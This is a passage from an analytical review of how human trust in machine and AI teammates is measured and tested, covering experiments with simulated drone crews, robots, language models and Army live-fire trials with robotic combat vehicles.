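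People's behaviour during easy tasks reveals especially little about their trust. In the study by Mangalindan and colleagues, people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. It succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts without obstacles and 75 per cent of attempts with them. People interrupted 18 per cent of the attempts with obstacles but only 0.6 per cent of those without. Operators interrupt easy attempts so rarely, whatever they think of the robot, that a test made up of such attempts would make a wary operator look trusting.

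Even on hard tasks, the number of interventions is a poor measure of calibration because it doesn't show which interventions were right. In an invented example, a machine classifies 200 aircraft as real or decoys and is right 160 times. Crew A follows every call. Crew B follows 144 of the right calls and 10 of the wrong ones. Crew C has heard that the machine is 80 per cent reliable and follows a random 80 per cent of its calls.

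| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right calls followed, of 160 | 160 | 144 | 128 |
| Wrong calls followed, of 40 | 40 | 10 | 32 |
| Share of all calls followed | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 160 (80%) | 174 (87%) | 136 (68%) |

Crew B's 174 correct decisions are the 144 right calls it followed plus the 30 wrong ones it rejected, assuming it corrected all 30. It relies on the machine less than crew A does but gets better results, because most of its overrides occur when the machine is wrong. A tester who took overrides as a sign of trouble would have preferred crew A, which made none. Crew C relies on the machine at exactly the rate the machine is right, yet does worst of all. Good calibration therefore requires people to rely on the machine in the right cases, and an overall rate of reliance can't show whether they do.

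A statistic from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a crew tells the machine's right calls from its wrong ones. Let H be the share of right calls that the crew follows and F the share of wrong calls that it follows. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For crew B, H is 144/160, or 0.90, and F is 10/40, or 0.25. The corresponding z values are 1.28 and −0.67, so d′ is about 1.96. Crew C follows both kinds of call at the same rate and scores zero. The formula can't handle crew A's rates of exactly 100 per cent, but a crew that follows everything has shown no ability to discriminate either.

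Crew B's score is less precise than it looks, because the machine made only 40 wrong calls. The crew's true rate of following wrong calls could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent, and its d′ anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5. Testers have to wait longer for errors from a better machine, which is one reason to plant some.

Rejecting a wrong call also helps only if the crew can then give the right answer. With two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. But if the machine had to name the type of aircraft, crew B might recognise that a call was wrong and still not know the right answer. If it corrected fewer than 16 of the 30 wrong calls it rejected, it would do worse than crew A, which relied on the machine blindly, despite being better at telling right calls from wrong ones.

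A high d′ also does not prove that crew B understands the machine, because the crew may have had a good view of the aircraft. Asking for forecasts beforehand, as in the proposal for trust level 6, would help to show which is the case.

### Messages between teammates

People reveal something about their trust by what they tell each other. A navigator who sends a pilot a new altitude limit before the pilot asks has anticipated a need, and presumably expects the pilot to use the information. Researchers call this anticipatory pushing of information, and can count how often it happens from a log of text messages without interrupting anyone.

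Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, tested whether such messages could measure trust. They studied 30 simulated drone crews, each with a human navigator, a human photographer and an "AI" pilot that was a trained experimenter following a script. After one routine mission, the crews flew four more in which screens lost data, links failed or the pilot misbehaved. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first mission and after the last.

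When things went wrong, people generally pushed more information, both to the AI pilot and to each other, and the largest number of messages went from the navigator to the pilot. But trust in the pilot appeared to fall. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that pushing information was associated with increased trust between the humans, but not with human trust in the AI. They suggest that participants were exerting more control over a pilot that was behaving strangely. People probably send more messages both to a partner they rely on and to one they are worried about, so a count of messages can't distinguish reliance from worry.

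The evidence for the human half of the result is shaky because the paper contradicts itself about it. According to the discussion, trust between the humans tended to rise under failures, but according to the results section, navigators trusted photographers significantly more in the routine mission. According to the abstract, pushing also fell in the human-AI pairs, but the results show that pushing from navigator to pilot rose. The study also compared averages across conditions and did not test whether people who pushed more trusted more.

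The set-up alone could have produced some of the difference. The pilot needed information from both humans to do anything, so they would have had to message it regardless of how much they trusted it. The script also never had the pilot volunteer information, so the humans could not get the same help from it that they gave each other. The pattern might be different with a machine that warned its partners about problems.

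Testers can learn more from messages by sorting them into facts ("New altitude limit ahead, 3,000 feet"), orders ("Descend now") and checks ("Confirm you have descended"). If the crew responds to failures mainly with orders and checks, it is probably supervising the machine more closely. Sorting requires judgement, but people can do it consistently. The two experimenters who recorded unprompted messages for Bhatti and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.87, where 0 means no better agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

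### What the body can reveal

Physiological signals can be recorded even when a person is too busy to answer questions. An electrocardiogram tracks heart activity, skin sensors detect sweat, an electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain, and eye trackers record where people look. Testers can use these signals to detect changes in arousal, effort and attention, often within seconds.

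None of these signals identifies trust. If a pilot's heart speeds up as a drone turns toward an enemy aircraft, the pilot may be afraid of the drone, the enemy or doing badly in front of a commander. A calm pilot may have well-founded confidence in the drone or may not have noticed that it has drifted off course. Eye tracking is probably the most useful signal, because looking at the drone's display is close to checking the drone. But a pilot who stops looking at the display may trust the drone, be overloaded or have lost track of what is happening.

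Mangalindan and colleagues point out that devices such as EEG caps limit where researchers can measure body signals. In a fighter cockpit, vibration, movement and a tight helmet would make the recordings worse. Bhatti and colleagues recorded heart signals and facial expressions from their crews but left them out of their analysis of trust.

Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory have proposed a toolkit that combines questionnaires with behaviour, communication and physiological signals, so that testers can follow a crew's trust in real time. Suppose a vehicle commander's heart rate jumps, they look at a robot's camera feed and they send the robot two orders in ten seconds. Together, these signals suggest worry about the robot far more strongly than the heart rate alone. If the commander had looked at a burning vehicle instead, the robot would probably not be the cause of the jump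 in heart rate. Software could then question the commander at the next quiet moment rather than at a fixed time.

Researchers still need something to check a toolkit's results against. If they tune the combined signal to match questionnaire answers, it will reproduce the questionnaire's errors. They can avoid this by changing the machine's reliability without telling the crew, then measuring which signals change and how soon.

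### Estimating hidden trust

Some researchers treat trust as a hidden quantity and infer it with a mathematical model. Mangalindan and colleagues assumed that each supervisor of their grocery robot was always in a state of either high or low trust. In their model, this state affects how likely the person is to interrupt the robot, and it can change after each attempt depending on whether the robot succeeded, failed or asked for help. They fitted the model's probabilities to what 33 students did over 71 attempts each, without using the students' survey answers.

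On the easy attempts, the fitted model has people letting the robot carry on almost every time in either state. With obstacles, they let it carry on 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. That difference is what allows an action to reveal a state. The model starts with an 82 per cent chance that trust is high. If a person then interrupts a hard attempt, Bayes' rule gives

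0.82 × 0.06 / (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57) ≈ 0.32

so a single interruption lowers the chance of high trust from 82 to 32 per cent. Letting the robot carry on raises it to 91 per cent. Letting it carry on with an easy attempt leaves it at 82.

This calculation shows how much an action could reveal. The study's running estimate is cruder. It tracks the robot's successes, failures and requests for help, and counts an interruption as one more bad experience.

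The estimates rose with people's ratings of their own trust, which supports calling the hidden state "trust". But nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10, so the comparison doesn't cover real distrust, and the model's estimates are least certain for the low-trust state. The estimated chance that a request for help on a hard task will restore lost trust is 13 per cent, with an uncertainty of 17 points. That is too uncertain to show that asking for help restores trust at all, although the paper presents it as a notable result.

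In a second experiment, with 18 usable participants, the robot used its trust estimate to decide when to ask for help. On hard tasks it asked unless it put the chance of high trust above 73 per cent. The median score was 84 points with this robot and 69 with one that ignored trust, and participants rated this robot higher on Schaefer's scale. The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because its designers had calculated that attempting a hard task was worth 1.02 points on average and asking for help was worth 1 point. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from asking for help on hard tasks. A comparison with a robot that asked equally often, but at random, would show how much the trust estimate added.

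The model by Williams and colleagues works in the other direction. It predicts trust from the machine's performance and needs no record of what the person does. In their study, 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. The central equation is

new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G

where performance is the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term average. A, B and G take different values depending on whether performance is above or below expectations, so trust can fall faster than it recovers. Williams and colleagues fitted these values to people's own reports of changes in trust during one session and tested the predictions on another.

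The participants fell into three groups. About 59 per cent, labelled ambivalent, gained and lost trust at similar rates. About 33 per cent were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. About 8 per cent, or four people, were optimistic. Models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller worst-case errors than models fitted to each person separately, apparently because people changed between sessions and the individual models had overfitted to the first session.

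B is negative for the pessimistic group, so in the model a better search slightly lowers their trust. Few people reason that way, so this group was probably responding to something the performance measure leaves out, such as whether the robots followed a sensible path.

Such a model could help a machine estimate, from only a few questions, when its supervisor's trust is likely to be falling. It is much less useful for finding a supervisor whose trust is miscalibrated, because it makes the same prediction for two pessimists who start with the same trust and watch the same search, even if only one of them is paying attention.

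### Measures for the whole team

Trust is one of many things that can go wrong in a team. The Institute for Defense Analyses catalogue by Wojton and colleagues sorts measures into capability (what the team brings to the test), interaction (how its members work together during the test) and performance (what results). Each category has measures for the team, the human and the machine.

| | Team | Human | Machine |
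|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Information flow, shared mission knowledge, clear and adaptable roles | Training, knowledge of the machine, flexibility, fitness | Mission knowledge, model of the world, sensors, software |
| Interaction | Shared awareness, team trust, interventions, shifts of control, transfer of workload | Awareness, trust, attention, workload, fatigue | Awareness, monitoring of threats, allocation and use of resources |
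| Performance | Quality of joint decisions, success, timeliness, efficiency | Quality of decisions, errors, reliance, timeliness | Quality of decisions, errors, robustness, timeliness |

The catalogue lists human trust in its interaction category and human reliance in its performance category, so a tester who follows it has to measure both. It also calls for matching measures for the human and the machine, so testers who assess a medic's attention and judgement should also assess how the rescue robot processes information and makes decisions.

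If survivors in the collapsed building reach the medic too slowly, the drone's sensors may be poor, which is a capability problem. The drone may instead find people quickly but send locations that the robot can't use, which is an information flow problem. Or the medic may distrust the robot and keep leaving patients to check on it. The first problem calls for a new sensor, the second for a new message format, and the third for a change in training or in the robot. A tester who measured only trust would miss the first two.

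Wojton and colleagues also warn against treating interventions as always good or always bad. Earlier research found that some intervention in a teammate's work improves performance, but too much harms it. Aiming for zero interventions would therefore be a mistake, as it would have been for crew B.

The catalogue is too long for any test to use in full, and many entries, such as intelligence and cohesion, are hard to measure well. It is most useful as a checklist before a trial and as a list of possible causes after a failure.

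### When people say one thing and do another

The clearest evidence that stated trust and reliance can diverge comes from a test of TOAST. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), 294 people recruited online sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings. They could let a software assistant called Helper do the sorting. Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for half the participants and 60 per cent for the rest. At first, participants chose whether to use Helper for one picture at a time. Later they chose for blocks of four, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error.

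TOAST scores partly followed Helper's performance. After the single items, scores fell among people with the poor Helper and held steady among those with the good one. After the blocks, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, although Helper had not changed. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have lost trust because they could no longer change their minds after each item.

The final TOAST scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how people used Helper. But the study measured use by how steeply a person's tendency to sort by hand rose with the penalty. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, even if their TOAST scores were 7 and 1. The result is therefore good evidence that TOAST doesn't predict how people respond to higher stakes, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't predict how much they rely on a machine overall.

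People also had little reason to rely on Helper even if they trusted it. They chose to sort by hand in 56 to 69 per cent of blocks, depending on the penalty. Telling a bullet from an empty casing is easy once someone has shown you the difference, so many participants could probably sort more accurately than Helper while correctly believing that it was right nine times out of ten. TOAST has no statement about the user's own skill, so its scores would not reflect this reason for not using Helper.

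The opposite mismatch, reliance without trust, is more dangerous in a cockpit. Porter and Fealing note that people may rely on a system because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. In the grocery study, people also rated how much they had relied on the robot, and the line that best fits the two ratings is

reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27

on scales from 0 to 10. Reliance rose with trust, but by less than one point for each point of trust. Taken literally, the line gives a person with no trust at all a reliance of 3.27, though no participant's trust was that low. Both numbers are also self-reports from the same moment, which probably makes the link look closer than it would between a rating and a logged action.

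Testers combine measures because a single measure can have several explanations. Suppose a pilot leaves a drone alone for ten minutes and misses a navigation fault that testers planted during that time. If the pilot rated the drone 7 out of 7 beforehand and had little else to do, overtrust is the likely cause, and the remedy is to show the pilot how the drone fails. If the pilot rated it 3 and was dealing with two other emergencies, the cause is probably workload, and lowering the pilot's trust further would not help.

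Averaging the measures into one trust score would hide disagreements between them. For example, a 7 on the questionnaire and a missed fault might average to what looks like moderate, healthy trust. It is better to report the measures side by side, along with the machine's actual reliability, and to investigate whenever they disagree.

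## Controlled experiments with machine teammates

When a pilot misses a planted fault, testers often cannot tell whether the pilot trusted the machine too much or was overloaded. An experiment can separate these causes by giving similar crews the same task and changing one thing, such as the machine's accuracy or what the crew believes about it. Most of the volunteers are students using the machine for the first time that day, so these experiments are better for studying how trust starts than how it settles after months of working together.

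### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a "synthetic teammate" to serve as the pilot in a simulated drone crew. Cooke, Demir and McNeese tested it with people in the other two roles (*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, 2016). A navigator planned the route and set limits on speed and altitude, and a photographer negotiated with the pilot over the speed and altitude needed for each picture. All three communicated by text chat.

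The pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates steps in human thinking such as recalling a fact or choosing the next action. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Before the experiment, it completed 120 test runs with simple software agents as partners and scored 889, above the average of about 765 that human pilots later scored.

Cooke and colleagues then compared 30 crews. Ten had the synthetic pilot, ten had a novice student, and ten had an experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

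| Pilot | Pilot's score | Crew's score | Efficiency at targets | Teamwork rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 608 | 293 | 820 | 2.25 |
| Novice student | 765 | 249 | 866 | 2.26 |
| Experimenter | 854 | 398 | 939 | 3.17 |

The synthetic pilot's score fell by almost a third when people replaced its software partners. People phrase things in ways that simple agents don't, and the model handled this variety poorly even though the researchers had given participants a message template. In four missions it stopped interacting with its crew, although they were sending well-formed messages on time.

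The analysis treated the crew scores from those four missions as missing and filled in estimates. That makes sense in a study of teamwork, but it is too generous for a test of the machine, because a real crew whose pilot stops answering has probably lost the mission. Counting the four missions as zero would lower the synthetic crews' average from 293 to about 270.

Cooke and colleagues describe the synthetic and novice crews as equal on this score because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). With only ten crews of each kind, the data are compatible with the synthetic crews being slightly worse or more than 100 points better. The experimenter's advantage is much clearer. The kind of pilot accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in crew scores, a large effect. Crews with the experimenter also improved with practice, while those with the synthetic pilot got worse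 between the first mission and the fifth, a decline that a one-mission trial would have missed.

The experimenter's crews volunteered the most information, averaging about 26 status updates, compared with 19 for the novice crews and 15 for the synthetic crews. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the synthetic crews never learned to anticipate one another, because they kept asking as many questions as before while other crews asked fewer. But the synthetic crews asked only 5.5 questions in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for the novice crews, so they had little room to ask fewer.

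The reported measures cover performance and teamwork rather than trust. They support the claim that the machine could fill the role about as well as a beginner on some measures, but they can't show whether its partners relied on it at the right moments.

### Whether distrust spreads

An experiment sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory studied trust directly. Twenty-two three-person teams carried out a reconnaissance mission in the video game Minecraft. Two people each supervised a robotic combat vehicle and the third coordinated. Researchers secretly performed the vehicles' supposedly autonomous functions, such as spotting possible infantry. The missions followed a script of six phases, each lasting 12 to 16 minutes. In phase 3, one vehicle broke down and the other had to help it. In phase 6, one vehicle's view was limited to three blocks ahead.

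After each phase, the two operators rated how much they could rely on their own vehicle, each human partner and the team, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1, own vehicle | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Operator 2, own vehicle | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Operator 1, whole team | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
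| Operator 2, whole team | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The breakdown lowered trust in the vehicles but not in the team, and trust in the vehicles had returned to its starting level by phase 5. The difference between how the vehicle ratings and the other ratings changed was moderate (partial eta squared of 0.11, or about 11 per cent of the variation left after accounting for other effects).

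However, operators also lost trust in vehicles that still worked. In 18 of the 22 teams, the broken vehicle belonged to operator 2, yet operator 1's trust fell further than operator 2's. The researchers suggest that the working vehicle's detour to help the other one made it seem less dependable. Operators may also have taken a fault in one vehicle as a sign that the other, which was the same kind of machine, might fail too.

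*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a similar effect among simulated drones. In a study at George Mason University, 161 students supervised four drones that labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every decision. Students who had a faulty drone but not this information gave all four drones similar trust ratings, which Shaw interprets as the faulty drone lowering trust in the good ones. Students who had the information rated the faulty drone lower than the rest.

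These results suggest that people readily judge a machine separately from its human partners but have more trouble judging similar machines individually. In Shaw's experiment, only one drone was faulty, so distrusting the others was a mistake. In a real fleet, it would often be sensible, because drones that run the same software tend to share its faults. Testers who see people lose trust in a whole fleet after one drone fails should therefore check whether the other drones could have the same fault.

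### The same behaviour from a person and a robot

The Air Force has also studied whether people forgive a human partner more easily than a robot. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises a series of studies with 953 participants online and 204 in person. Participants lent real money to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then paid them back. They believed the runner was either a person or a robot, but the runner's behaviour was pre-recorded.

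The runner performed well for two rounds, then let the lender down in the next two. The failure took one of three forms, which match the grounds for trust that Razin and Alexander describe. To suggest poor ability, the runner bumped into buildings and missed boxes. To suggest poor integrity, it collected plenty of boxes but broke its promise about how much to return. To suggest a lack of benevolence, it went for boxes whose value it could not share. In each case the lender got back half the loan, so only the apparent reason differed.

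In the in-person study, ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell further than ratings of the human's after failures of ability and benevolence, but not after failures of integrity. In the online study, ratings of the human fell further overall. An earlier study, in which the partner returned too little for no visible reason, found no significant difference between human and robot over time. The conclusion in the report's summary that people are biased against robots is too strong for such mixed results, especially as Alarcon gives no effect sizes and no separate sample size for each study.

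People's behaviour was more consistent. In the in-person study, participants lent less after a failure, and the size of the drop did not depend on whether they blamed a human or a robot. Alarcon also describes an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which the same software controlled partners labelled "human" and "robot". Participants reported more trust in the "human" but treated both the same. A tester who relied on questionnaires could therefore find a bias that has no effect on what operators do.

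People's beliefs about a partner can still affect how they work with it. In a second experiment by Cooke and colleagues, every pilot was human, but half the crews were told that theirs was synthetic. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, which looks like an attempt to keep control. They also liked the pilot more and reported less workload in later missions.

Shaw ran an experiment close to the test proposed earlier for whether the word "teammate" matters. Sixty people defended ships against missiles with a partner described as either a teammate or a tool. Participants who heard "teammate" gave higher ratings on six of ten measures, including trust, but scored no better on the task. This supports Shneiderman's worry that the word can raise trust in a machine without making the machine more trustworthy. The experiment did not measure whether people also accepted more of the partner's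 mistakes, which would make the extra trust dangerous.

In a follow-up with another 60 people, some set goals and agreed on roles with their partner beforehand, while others played a cooperative version of Tetris. Setting goals and roles raised nine of the ten ratings and improved scores. Agreeing on roles seems to matter much more than the label.

### The 70 per cent threshold

Performance is the strongest known influence on trust in robots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. Performance therefore accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in trust. The correlation was 0.45 for other attributes of the robot (such as its transparency), 0.27 for the person's ability and 0.17 for features of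 the task.

Razin and Alexander, citing Lee and See, say that users do not come to trust a system that performs below 70 to 85 per cent. But Lee and See's 2004 review reports estimates from 60 to 90 per cent for the point below which trust drops quickly, and it stresses that this point depends on the system and the context.

There is little later evidence for a threshold. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja searched for experiments since 2010 on how a teammate's error rate affects trust and found only three that met their criteria. In the most relevant, by Yu and colleagues, 30 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of a quality monitor that was right between 30 and 90 per cent of the time. Trust fell when accuracy was below about 70 per cent. But participants' trust started below the monitor's accuracy and gradually approached it, which suggests that they were tracking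 its accuracy rather than applying a cut-off.

The number 70 also has a separate origin in research on performance. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids and found that when an aid was right less than about 70 per cent of the time, people did worse with it than without it. This finding is about when an aid is useful, which does not always match whether people trust it.

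How accurate a machine must be before someone should rely on it depends on what its errors cost. Another of Shaw's experiments shows this well. Participants shared an air-defence task with an automated partner, and each had a zone to protect. If the partner destroyed a "red" enemy in its own zone, the participant gained 50 points. If the participant stepped in and destroyed it there, they gained only 30. An enemy that got through cost 30. Suppose the partner succeeds with probability p, and the participant never misses and has attention to spare. Leaving the enemy to the partner is then better when

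50p − 30(1 − p) > 30

which means that p must be above 0.75. If a missed enemy cost 300 points instead, the threshold would be 94 per cent. If the cost stayed at 30 but the participant hit only half the time, it would fall to about 38 per cent.

The range of 70 to 85 per cent is therefore a poor entry requirement for machine teammates. A drone that is right 85 per cent of the time about which aircraft to shoot at is unacceptable, but a rescue drone is well worth having even if it finds only 40 per cent of the survivors nobody else can reach.

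Passing a threshold doesn't guarantee trust either. In another experiment in Dreslin and Baweja's review, Dietvorst and colleagues had more than 2,000 participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. The person's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error in one task and 90 to 97 per cent more in another. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes still tended to choose the person's forecasts.

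### When explanations help and when they mislead

In the four-drone experiment, telling students each drone's accuracy brought their trust closer to the level that accuracy warranted, but helped their performance much less. Their results still showed signs of the faulty drone pulling the others down. A person who knows which drone is unreliable still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, and the students had at most 2.5 seconds to look at each photograph.

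Explanations of individual answers may not solve this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the third experiment in Dreslin and Baweja's review, Suresh and colleagues gave 175 people an aid for comparing images. Participants mostly accepted its good advice and rejected its bad advice, but they tended to accept plausible wrong advice when the images were crowded with detail. Giving them more information from the aid had no effect on their trust.

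Extra information also takes effort to read. Dreslin and Baweja analysed 46 comments from eight employees of a US national laboratory who had judged a language model's answers to 20 queries. The employees complained that the model was "chatty" and gave them material they had not requested, and one wrote that the clumsy language made them suspicious. They also hesitated to trust answers on subjects they did not know, such as the chemical composition of Jupiter. One searched the web for independent evidence, which is sensible but requires much of the work the model was meant to save, and a pilot would not have time for it.

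Dreslin and Baweja recommend making algorithms more human-like to strengthen trust. That would be a mistake unless people trust the algorithm less than it deserves. An explanation that increases people's acceptance of right and wrong answers equally only makes the machine more persuasive.

### Giving volunteers something to lose

Lee and See's definition of trust requires that a person be vulnerable. A student who loses a simulated drone loses almost nothing, and experimenters can't ethically make volunteers more vulnerable by putting them in real danger.

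Money is one substitute. In the air-defence experiment, Shaw gave each of 30 participants $50 and told them they would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored below a set level. People with $40 at stake let fewer enemies through and stepped into the machine's zone more often, but they did not score significantly higher. This may be because the scoring system gave fewer points for enemies destroyed by stepping in.

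Shaw takes the result as a sign that high stakes make operators rely too little on automation and add to their own workload. Participants relied on it too little only if the machine would have stopped more than about three-quarters of the enemies they took from it, and Shaw doesn't report how many it would have stopped. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference in score. Participants were risking money the experimenters had just given them, which probably feels different from risking their own.

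Virtual reality is another substitute. The Johns Hopkins escape rooms made partners depend on each other for their characters' survival. For example, one player had to jump between high platforms while the other stood on a lever that kept the platforms in place. Acid slowly rose around the player on the lever, who could jump to safety at any time but would probably kill their partner's character. A player whose character died usually experienced a fast simulated fall, which was unpleasant but harmless.

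Marble and colleagues analysed data from 28 laboratory employees who each solved four puzzles, two with a human partner and two with a software partner. The researchers sometimes misled them about which partner they had. Before the first puzzle, half wanted to start with the software partner. After two puzzles, about 68 per cent preferred a human, and about 90 per cent wanted a human for a hypothetical tie-breaker for first place.

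The partners' behavior does not easily explain this growing preference, because participants generally could not tell the partners apart. On the two easier puzzles, participants even scored higher when they believed they were playing with software. They may have wanted a human when the stakes were highest because of what they already thought about machines. Marble and colleagues call the results preliminary, partly because the third puzzle was so hard that only one participant escaped.

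The experiment also can't show that the simulated danger affected trust, since there was no version without it. All the participants enjoyed video games and had played a well-known puzzle game, so they were probably used to dying on screen. Researchers could test the danger's effect by giving some players the same puzzles at floor level. If those players relied on their partners in the same way as the others, the height and the acid would add discomfort but no useful sense of risk.

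### Teams with language models

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve on the better member's performance when that member was the person, and to reduce it when that member was the AI. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions. Most of these experiments predate today's language models.

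In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues found a larger gap between language models working alone and people using them. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. People did worse than the models alone because they left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the model's replies.

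Current models are stronger and may be better at asking for missing details. But as a model improves, a person has fewer of its mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule it wrongly, so it may be harder for the team to outperform its best member. There can still be good reasons to keep the person, such as responsibility for the use of force. In that case, testers should measure separately how much the person's involvement reduces performance on ordinary cases and how many serious errors it prevents, because an average score combines the two effects.

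### Simulated people as test subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the people too, using human digital twins, which are computer models that imitate how a person would respond. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the human members of a team working with AI. They tested five models with three kinds of prompt and ran each combination 20 times, producing 300 simulated conversations.

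The researchers compared these conversations with the chat logs of one successful team from a US military research programme. All five models were too positive. Most also used more subjective language than the real team, and challenges to authority were rare. GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time, corrected its positivity best when its prompt included the real team's logs. The researchers used the same logs to judge realism, so the model may have improved partly by copying them. A fairer test would give the model one team's logs and compare its output with another's.

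The comparison also covered only how the twins talked. Nguyen and colleagues had planned a validation study of trust but had not yet run it. They accept that twins lack the emotions, bodies and senses behind many human reactions, and expect them to be a poor guide to how people respond to a robot's appearance or to a breach of integrity. The twins' excessive positivity is also a problem for testers, because an operator who never gets annoyed with a machine will make almost any machine look acceptable.

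Kalluri's model, from March 2026, is simpler and easier to inspect. It simulates people and robots as agents that follow explicit rules, such as raising trust after a success and lowering it after a failure. Kalluri collected no new human data and instead checked the model against the correlations in Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis. The model's correlations fell within the meta-analysis's margins of error for four of the eight factors. Reliability matched almost exactly, at 0.59 against 0.60, but the model underestimated the effects of warmth, expertise and experience with the robot. The check is partly circular, because Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set some of the model's rules.

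Kalluri's least reliable robots ended up the most trusted, with a final trust score of 73 out of 100, against 38 for the most reliable robots. This is mostly because Kalluri set initial trust at 70 for the unreliable robots and 20 for the reliable ones. Trust rose by only 3 points for the unreliable robots, compared with 18 for the reliable ones. The two scenarios also differed in how openly the robots explained themselves and how often they communicated. The result suggests that early impressions can last, but it isn't evidence that people come to trust robots because the robots fail.

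Such models are still useful for screening designs. Suppose engineers have 50 ways for a drone to report what it is doing. Simulated operators could reveal which ones produce contradictory messages or send 20 alerts in a minute, and the engineers could drop those before recruiting pilots. Simulated operators cannot show that pilots would trust the remaining designs, because a simulated operator's trust comes from rules that a programmer wrote or from patterns in text that a language model has learned. The synthetic pilot's fall from 889 points to 608 shows how misleading simulated partners can be, even in a comparison that only involved exchanging information about a flight. To find out whether pilots trust a drone, and whether they are right to, testers have to have pilots work with it.

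## Trials with soldiers, pilots and flight-test crews

In 2020, the US Army ran a trial in which twelve soldiers from one platoon took part in live-fire exercises with armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. Four soldiers crewed two modified armoured vehicles, which served as command posts. The other eight formed four crews that controlled the robotic vehicles; operators drove and gunners fired. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the exercises.

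### Live fire at Fort Carson

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) compared the crews' shooting with the soldiers' opinions of the equipment. Evaluators scored the shooting by the Army's standard for crewed vehicles, which requires 70 points out of 100 to pass an engagement. Three of the four crews scored at least 600 out of 700 over seven engagements. The fourth, which had the least experience, scored 299 because it was slow to find and destroy its targets. Together, the crews passed 23 of 28 engagements.

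The soldiers' ratings of the equipment were much less impressive. They rated the cameras and other systems for seeing around the vehicle on a scale from 0 to 100. The robotic-vehicle crews also rated their agreement with statements about the vehicle on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Average rating | Trust in cameras and similar systems (0–100) | Vehicle is safe (1–7) | Vehicle is trustworthy (1–7) | Vehicle's autonomous ability (1–7) |
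|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic vehicle, operators | 25.9 | 1.86 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| Robotic vehicle, gunners | 50.6 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Command vehicle, operators | 52.3 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Command vehicle, gunners | 42.9 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The crews could shoot well without trusting the machine because they chose to do many tasks by hand. The gunnery scores are therefore good evidence that soldiers can find and hit targets through a remote vehicle's cameras and gun, but poor evidence about the vehicle's autonomy, which the crews were reluctant to use.

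The soldiers had reasons to be cautious. Vehicle displays had technical faults, the vehicle could only drive slowly in autonomous mode, and soldiers may not have been able to see why a system had failed. Brewer and colleagues describe some soldiers' trust as "less than optimal", which implies that more trust would have been better. But their paper has no figures for how often the vehicles failed, so operators who gave the vehicle an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness might have trusted it too little, or about as much as it deserved.

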